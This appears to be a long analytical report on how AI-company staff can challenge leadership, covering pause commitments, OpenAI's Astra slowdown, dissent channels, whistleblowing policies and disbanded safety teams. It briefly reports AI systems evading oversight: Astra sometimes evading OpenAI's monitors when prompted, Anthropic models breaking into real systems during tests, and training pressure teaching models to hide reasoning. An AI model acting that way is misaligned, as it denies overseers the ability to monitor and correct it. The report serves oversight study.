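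In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called the change a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anyone who wanted to argue that the company's defenses against such insiders were too weak for that launch could no longer cite the standard.

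The February 2026 change went much further. In version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In the passage Axios quoted, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

This argument can be right. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with its next model, and a careless rival has a 3% chance if it gets there first. A pause to improve safeguards would cut the careful company's risk to 0.2%, but with probability *q* the rival overtakes it. The total risk if the company pauses is then

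0.2%(1 − q) + 3%q

which is below 1% only if *q* is less than about 29%. If the rival is close behind, pausing makes things worse.

But *q* depends on who is in the race and how long the pause lasts. A company could therefore promise to pause unless it is likely to be overtaken, and state what evidence would show this. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Safety staff can check these conditions and object if one is not met.

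Anthropic's new position gives internal forecasters weaker grounds for challenging leadership. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free, as any company is, to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. Since February, employees can no longer say that the policy requires a pause. They have to argue that a pause is wise, to executives who have already written that pausing alone could be dangerous.

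Two weeks before withdrawing the promise, Anthropic had said that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A critic could reasonably suspect that the company gave up the commitment because it might soon have had to honor it. Anthropic could reply that it knew more about the race than it had in 2023, and that withdrawing a promise is more honest than leaving one in place that it would break. Axios reported that Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in June, which fits the company's claim that it objects only to stopping alone. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But if every company waits for the rest, none of their safety teams can rely on a firm commitment.

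### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI's 2026 slowdown involved several pauses with different causes. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the Hugging Face breach | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored some of them | The breach |
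| After the breach, for two weeks | Paused RL training on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The need to secure its training systems |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra might be Critical |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | The need for safer training environments and more evidence of alignment |
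| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra | |

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework describes controls only for the High level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. The company was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

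OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra on August 7. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework, because on August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical, listed stricter controls the same day, and stopped whatever did not comply. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped everything, because it was still defining and introducing its requirements over the following weeks and so did not yet have the standard that the framework demanded. The wording allows either reading, since safeguards can be "specified" before they are in place, and in practice OpenAI's own leadership chose which one to follow.

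The breach probably did at least as much as the threshold to slow the company down. Although the breach involved a different model, OpenAI said in September that the two-week pause in training came in its aftermath. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same order of events. OpenAI told journalists in August that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and some of them clearly followed from the suspected rating. On August 7, for example, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. But a company that has just let a model break into someone else's systems has strong reasons to be careful whatever its policy requires, so the Astra case can't show how much a threshold would slow a company down without a breach.

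Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was Critical, the threshold was less useful to staff. The remaining question was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase the framework does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for protections against misuse, even at the High level.

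The evidence on Astra was mixed, and reasonable people could have wanted another month before launch. The new model refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before launch but had limited time and could not finish testing how easily the model's behavior could escape monitoring when it worked as an agent.

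OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card attributes that conclusion to both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination, so the group and leadership seem to have agreed by launch. The test for a successful challenge is therefore half met. OpenAI had a definite plan, since it described the delayed run as its largest planned one, and it made real sacrifices. But the only advice from the group that OpenAI has made public supported the release.

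Another, less noticed change at OpenAI gives staff more direct power. If the company's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This works like a hold, because the activity stops by default and whoever wants to continue has the burden of proof. OpenAI also required new Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes blocking safeguards among its controls. The 30-minute rule covers individual runs, though, and the chief executive still decides whether to launch a model.

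Anthropic had a similar problem but responded differently. It had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It may have fixed the problem by then. But after February its safety staff no longer had a promise to pause that they could hold the company to, so executives could conclude that the guardrails were enough without explaining why such a promise didn't apply.

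### Decisions made without a clear threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Those organizations were to use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with extra safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

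The Mythos case counts as "terms changed". Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, although news of a model too dangerous to sell widely was also good advertising. The case does not pass the test on the public evidence, because outsiders don't know whether anyone at Anthropic had planned a general launch or whether staff had to argue against one.

The restriction also seems to have come more from leadership's judgment than from a fixed threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyberattacks among the abilities to investigate and mentioned limited or gradual access as a possible response, but did not require it. If Anthropic's leaders had wanted a general launch instead, staff who disagreed could have pointed only to that suggestion.

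OpenAI went further on September 28, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, when it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, both attributed the decision to safety. This is a "stopped" case, the last of the five stages, and the company gave up a finished product. If safety staff opposed the launch while executives still wanted it, the decision would be the clearest successful challenge at any AI company so far. But the executives may have seen the test results and agreed at once, so that nobody had to challenge them.

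## Internal dissent channels

An employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous may have no threshold to cite, or may interpret the threshold differently from executives. A dissent channel lets that employee raise an objection without relying on a manager to pass it on. US government agencies have run such channels for decades, and their history gives some idea of what a channel can change.

### What to ask about a channel

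Suppose an evaluator at an AI company thinks a test of a new model's hacking ability was too easy, and the launch is three weeks away. If only employees may file reports, a contractor who noticed the same problem has no way to raise it. If the report goes to the executive who approved the test, that executive will be judging their own decision. A 30-day deadline for replies falls after the launch, unless the launch has to wait for the reply. If nobody keeps the report, directors who ask a year later what staff knew will not find out. If only the evaluator learns the outcome, colleagues can't tell whether filing a report is worth the trouble.

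Many channels accept anonymous reports, but anonymity protects the writer only if many people could have written the report. If only five people saw a test result, an executive who reads a complaint about it can narrow the writer down to those five. Forecasting and evaluation teams are small and often work with restricted information, so their members get less protection from anonymity than most employees do.

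### The State Department

The US State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to object to foreign policy, but not to complain about personnel matters. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, handles the messages and passes them to the department's most senior officials. Under the department's rules, the office should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally reply in full within 30 to 60. The disputed policy stays in force in the meantime. The rules forbid reprisals, yet staff send only a handful of messages in a typical year.

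In January 2017 President Trump barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. About 1,000 State Department employees reportedly signed a dissent message arguing that the ban would not make the country safer. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Courts blocked the order, and in March the administration replaced it with a version that left out Iraq. The Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018. Lobbying by Iraq and the Pentagon, together with the lawsuits, explains the changes at least as well as the dissent message does.

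On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned through the State Department's Dissent Channel that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that Afghan forces could collapse after American troops left. They urged the department to prepare faster to evacuate Afghans who had worked for the United States. Kabul fell on August 15, 23 working days later, so a reply at the normal pace would have come too late, but Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, answered sooner. He later told Congress that he had read the message and taken it into account, and that the staff had not predicted a collapse before the troops left.

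The Kabul message therefore reached the "answered" stage. It may have gone further, because the White House announced evacuation flights the day after the staff sent it. But officials had been planning those flights for weeks, so the message probably added little more than urgency.

The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the purpose of the US State Department's Dissent Channel was largely to contain dissent and keep it from leaking to the press. An AI company could have the same motive. An employee who has filed a report may put off going to the board or resigning while waiting for a reply, and the company may launch the model before the reply comes.

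Confidentiality also has a legitimate use. When a House committee demanded the Kabul message in 2023, the department resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their words. It eventually let committee members read a copy without the signers' names. This was a reasonable compromise because overseers need to know what the warning said and when it arrived more than who wrote it.

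### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has separate procedures for dissent from pending and final decisions. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. The managers responsible for the draft must then respond in writing, and the official who signs the document considers both sides before the agency issues it, so filing a non-concurrence comes close to placing a hold on the document.

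An employee who disagrees with a settled agency position can file a differing professional opinion. The employee first tries to resolve the matter informally, then submits a written case. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel investigates and writes a report, the manager decides and explains the decision, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official. The agency can publish the file if the employee agrees. The agency's existing position stands during this process, but staff are expected to report any immediate danger at once by a faster route.

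Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. Geologists had found a fault offshore, and Peck argued that it could shake the plant harder than its license allowed. He wanted the reactors shut until the owner showed that they were safe. The panel disagreed with him, the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

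Peck's challenge did not meet the test for success, but he got much more than the signers of the travel ban message did. People outside his chain of command examined his technical argument, and anyone can now read their reasons. But a panel takes experienced engineers away from other work for months, which may be why a staff of about 3,000 files only a handful of opinions in a typical year.

Fear is another likely reason. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisal, some employees who had raised differing views said they had suffered for it, often subtly, such as through worse appraisals or fewer chances of promotion. Such claims are hard to verify, since their managers may have rated them poorly before they filed. But people decide whether to file based on what they believe will happen to them, and a rule against reprisals won't reassure someone who has watched a colleague's career stall after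 filing.

### NASA

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get better images of the wing and failed each time, though the military could have taken them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a mandatory requirement for the images and ended the request when nobody would claim one. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

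The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had put engineers in the position of proving that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove that it was safe. The engineers needed images of the shuttle to do this, but could not get them without first showing a need for them. AI safety staff would face the same problem if they needed computing power for a test that could reveal danger, but leadership required evidence of danger before approving the test.

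Images might not have saved the crew. The board judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been very risky but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. Still, asking for the images would have taken very little effort compared with what was at stake.

NASA later gave senior engineers, safety officers and medical officers "technical authority", with funding and reporting lines separate from the programs they review. It also adopted a formal dissent procedure. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of both management and technical authority. They can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. When a decision puts people at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who would bear it must consent.

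The 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew it to the International Space Station in June for a planned stay of about a week. On the way, the capsule leaked helium and several thrusters failed. Boeing maintained that it could bring them home safely, but many NASA engineers were unsure how the thrusters would behave on the return. On August 24, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

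The decision passes the test for a successful challenge. NASA had planned to return the crew on Starliner, engineers gave reasons not to, and leadership changed the plan even though this took two other astronauts off the next SpaceX flight and embarrassed both NASA and Boeing. Starliner then landed safely without a crew, but that is little evidence that NASA was too cautious, because a capsule with a 1 in 20 chance of fatal failure would still land safely 19 times in 20.

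In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and published an investigation that harshly criticized leadership. Some staff described shouting in meetings and said managers had dismissed views that did not fit the result they wanted. So the dissent rules probably deserve only part of the credit. NASA's leaders also remembered Columbia and had another spacecraft available. And NASA was Boeing's customer, whereas an AI company decides whether the model it sells is safe.

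### Company hotlines

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the best-known evidence from business. It analyzes more than a million reports that employees of roughly 1,000 US public companies made through systems run by NAVEX, a hotline operator. Companies whose staff filed more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In an earlier summary for the *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting, a fairly large but not unusual difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

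This is a correlation, because nobody assigned companies at random to receive more reports. Managers who encourage staff to speak up may also follow the law more carefully, which could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because companies with more misconduct should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotlines look worse than they are. The researchers accounted for differences such as company size, but they could not measure everything about how a company is run.

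The result is evidence against the common assumption that many reports are a sign of a bad company. It is less informative about catastrophic risk, since most hotline reports concern problems like harassment, theft or accounting. An investigator can often establish whether someone falsified an invoice, but whether a model's safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgment, and the person accused of getting it wrong may be the chief executive.

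### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It handles other misconduct under policies that were not public at the time. Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

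Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports used to go to the officer by default, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. A revision in February 2026 added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. In the July version, if a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The president, Daniela Amodei, is a director, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, so Anthropic could meet this requirement without telling anyone outside management.

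Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found baseless. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. The quarterly update is the best feature of the policy, because directors can notice if management keeps dismissing the same complaint.

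The officer's other duties create a conflict of interest. The officer approves decisions to develop and launch models, interprets the policy, and receives reports that the company has broken it. If an employee reports that a launch broke the policy, the officer probably approved that launch, so the complaint is arguably about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by sending every complaint about a launch to someone who had no part in approving it.

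Anthropic's narrower scaling policy also gives employees fewer breaches to report. Because the company no longer promises to pause, failing to pause breaches the policy only in the few situations where it still commits to delay, such as when it has a clear lead over all competitors. A forecaster who thinks a Risk Report understates the danger may likewise have no breach to report, because Anthropic can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong estimate. The outside review that Anthropic plans to commission about once a year will also check procedures rather than conclusions.

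Anthropic must share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and it notes that they can object if the public version hides too much. This gives that forecaster some protection, because an anonymous complaint based on the full report could have come from any of at least 200 people instead of five.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the company for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version that gives its Compliance team the central role (OpenAI 2026).

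The new policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and updates the employee within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as alleged retaliation, it may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

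OpenAI encourages staff to raise AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards, gaps in red teaming and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, in ordinary discussions first. This is sensible because the people in those discussions know the technical details. An employee who wants more attention for a concern can then take it to Compliance, openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and either decides that the right people are already dealing with the matter or sends it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous filer when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

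Compliance has to determine whether "the right decision makers" are acting on sufficient information. A compliance team can reasonably judge that, though it could not resolve a dispute about what a model can do. But if the chief executive has already read a forecaster's warning and rejected it, the right decision maker has the information, and Compliance can close the case. The procedure is therefore more useful for a warning that has not reached leadership than for a challenge to leadership.

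The split also gives employees who want a reply by a deadline a reason to accuse a colleague of breaking the rules on purpose. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, which has deadlines, but treats other failures to follow the Preparedness Framework as safety concerns, which have none. Even the 30-day limit can be too long. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so someone who filed a misconduct report on the day of the announcement might have received the first update after the launch.

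| | Anthropic: breaches of the scaling policy | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Everyone working for OpenAI, including contractors | Everyone working for OpenAI, including contractors |
| Who receives it | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | The employee's choice of manager, Compliance, HR, Legal and others | Compliance, if ordinary discussion fails |
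| Deadline for a reply | None; investigation is to be prompt | Two business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update | None |
| Does work stop meanwhile? | No such promise | No such promise | No such promise |
| What is recorded | The report and the findings | Compliance tracks each concern | Compliance tracks each concern |
| Who learns the outcome | The board, every quarter | The employee, within privacy limits; perhaps the board's audit committee | The employee is told when the review ends; others if Compliance escalates |

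Neither company promises to delay a launch while it considers a report. If every employee had a general right to stop work, one person could hold up a launch indefinitely with weak objections. But the NRC's non-concurrence procedure shows that an organization can require an answer to an objection before it acts, without giving every employee a veto.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still lacked a way to appeal, a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and regular reports to the board on how staff use the channel. AIWI also noted that the policy did not include the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports.

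OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An exception like this is necessary, because otherwise a poor performer could avoid criticism by filing a report. But NRC employees described bad appraisals as a subtle form of punishment, and an employee who received one would struggle to prove whether it was honest or retaliatory.

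AIWI advises staff at any AI company to consult a lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. This makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people report internally first, including 75% of those with successful cases at the commission. An employer can also hardly punish someone for an outside report it doesn't know about.

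### How often staff use the channels

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a figure. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or safeguards against them.

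A count of zero reports could mean that staff had nothing to report or that nobody dared to. If the chance of a serious breach is 20% and staff would report one 30% of the time, receiving no reports lowers that chance only to 15%. If they would report one 90% of the time, it falls to about 2%. The same arithmetic applies to a forecasting team that suppresses its flags.

METR's review also shows that errors can go uncorrected when nobody uses the reporting channel. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The reporting channel had not prompted this correction, and staff may have had nothing to file because the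 error was not necessarily a breach of any policy.

Outside ratings of whistleblowing policies can't yet replace figures on how often staff use the channels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) scored the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria and gave Anthropic an average of 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, so Google's score rests largely on its answers to a survey. Some scores are also questionable. The index gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI could not find that channel.

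Publishing even a yearly count of reports would help, particularly if labs also disclosed how many reports changed a decision and how long filers waited for an answer. Large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens already publish whistleblowing statistics. Some AI companies have been reluctant to release even their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for their publication, one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

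## Control over jobs, budgets and reporting lines

OpenAI prohibits managers from cutting an employee's responsibilities as punishment for filing a report. But companies also change people's jobs, budgets and managers for ordinary reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a given change was a punishment. Leadership can therefore leave unwelcome warnings unanswered and weaken the team that keeps raising them.

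### Ways to weaken a team

If evaluators advise two more months of testing before a launch, leadership could argue with them. It could also move the team's head to a more prestigious job, leaving the team to a deputy the executives hardly know. It could cut the team's computing power, restrict its access to the newest model to prevent leaks, spread its members across product groups, or dismiss one of them for breaking a rule. Any of these would make it harder for the team to press its advice, without leadership having to explain why the advice was wrong.

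A budget cut can make an honest report more reassuring. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 1% of attempts. If the team can afford 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If it can afford only 30, the chance falls to 26%, and the team will usually report that the model never succeeded. An executive who reads the report should ask how many attempts the team made, because no successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%.

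All of these changes can have innocent explanations. Computing power is scarce, secrets leak, and good managers get promoted. It helps to ask whether someone else took over the work with the same access and authority, and whether the company treated its other teams the same way.

### Risk officers at banks

The best quantitative evidence on reporting lines comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer judges whether the bank is taking too much risk, and so may have to oppose its most profitable departments. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested many of these officers at once.

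Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the return on equity and shareholder returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though this mostly meant smaller losses. The usual signs of good governance, such as a high proportion of independent directors, mostly had no clear relation to performance or went with worse results.

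*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) looked at power more broadly, at 74 large US bank holding companies. The two economists combined several facts about each company into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
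- how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its independent members had banking experience

Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. These companies also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Keys and colleagues (2009) found that subprime mortgage lenders' loans defaulted less often when the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

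Cautious banks may be more willing to appoint a powerful risk officer, so none of this proves that such an officer makes a bank safer. Suppose 40 out of 100 banks are cautious and lose 20% of their value in a crisis, while the other 60 are bold and lose 40%, whoever the risk officer reports to. If the officer reports to the board at 30 of the cautious banks and 15 of the bold ones, those 45 banks will lose 27% on average and the other 55 will lose 36%. A researcher would find a gap of almost 10 percentage points even though the reporting line had no effect.

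The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer for that reason, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of the problem by comparing each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. But if a new chief executive strengthened the risk officer and cut back on risky lending in the same year, the cut would still look like the officer's effect.

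I would be a mistake to dismiss the results, though, since three groups of researchers using different measures of power found the same pattern.

There is moderately good evidence that a risk officer's rank and reporting line matter. An AI company could easily calculate most of Ellul and Yerramilli's index for its own head of safety.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was getting out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. HBOS gave the top risk job to Jo Dawson, who, according to Moore, was a sales manager with no experience in risk management.

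Moore brought a legal claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 on terms that kept him quiet. KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated his allegations at the bank's request and rejected them. In 2008 HBOS nearly collapsed and needed a government rescue. Moore told his story to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, and Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, resigned the same week.

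A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the risk function at HBOS was weak by design and had low standing compared with the divisions it was supposed to check. This supports Moore's account of his position more than his forecast, because he had worried mainly about sales to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from corporate lending, much of it tied to property. HBOS also maintained that he had lost his job in a reorganization. But his successors had little power to stop anything, so even a better forecast might not have helped them.

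### Government foresight offices

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Its governing board had six members from each party, so neither party could easily dictate its conclusions. The office produced about 750 reports. After Republicans won both houses in the 1994 election, Congress cut off its funding of about $22 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995.

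Critics said the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. The new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and an office whose benefits arrive years later is easy to cut. The balanced board protected what the office wrote, but a simple majority could still end its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists in law, without staff or money. The Government Accountability Office, another agency that works for Congress, began doing technology assessments on a small scale in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019.

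The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973 to compare America's long-term military position with that of its rivals, was protected by the reputation of its first director, Andrew Marshall. He was hard to remove and kept the job until 2015, under presidents of both parties. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned. The order also called for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities, which would let Hegseth shape its replacement.

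Hegseth may have had good reasons for closing the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Senator Charles Grassley had complained for years that it spent money on outside contracts and produced few net assessments. An office that rarely has to justify itself can become complacent, and its sponsor needs some way to deal with that. But a sponsor with the power to close the office could also use it when the office's work is sound but unwelcome.

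### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised them 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years.

TechCrunch reported that OpenAI often turned down the team's requests for even a fraction of this. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research. Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had left the committee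 by September.

Computing power was only one reason the team broke up. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so he might have left even if OpenAI had treated his team well. A team that loses both its leaders at once may also be hard to keep together.

The wording also made the promise hard to enforce. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it had later. If the company had 100 units then and 400 a year later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%. Because OpenAI had four years to deliver, the team could not prove after ten months that the company had broken the promise. A promise of a fixed share each quarter would have been much easier to check.

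In the summer of 2024, Altman said that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety across the company, according to an article carried by CapEdge. The company decides what counts as safety work, so this promise may be less generous than the original, though it sounds more so. The team that received the original promise no longer existed, so it could not object.

### Preparedness and other teams

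OpenAI's Preparedness team lost its first two heads within about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work, but by April 2025 Candela had stepped down and become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

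After Candela's move, OpenAI said several teams now shared the preparedness work and that it had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. It advertised for a new head of preparedness at the end of 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team less than six months later.

The Financial Times' report was one of several about OpenAI closing teams concerned with AI's dangers or the company's mission.

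| Team | When it closed | Where its people and work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left; the other members joined other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist"; its staff joined other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Separate leaders for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |

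These teams had different jobs. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven employees and promoted the company's stated mission. Brundage's team advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

OpenAI also reorganizes often. In April 2026 it lost its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and a senior technology executive in one day, according to The Next Web. When Johannes Heidecke, who led safety, left later that year, the company gave another leader, Glaese, a wider role. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, has defended embedding safety work in research.

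There is a reasonable case for placing risk specialists within the research organization, since an isolated team often knows less. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025, when the Preparedness team had no permanent head, so the work can evidently continue without one. However, a specialist in biological risk who reports through the research organization has less reason to assess the launch as a whole. If three specialists each have moderate doubts about a model, someone still has to consider those doubts together and tell the chief executive to wait. That is harder for someone whose position changes hands or disappears every year or so.

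### The dismissals of October 2026

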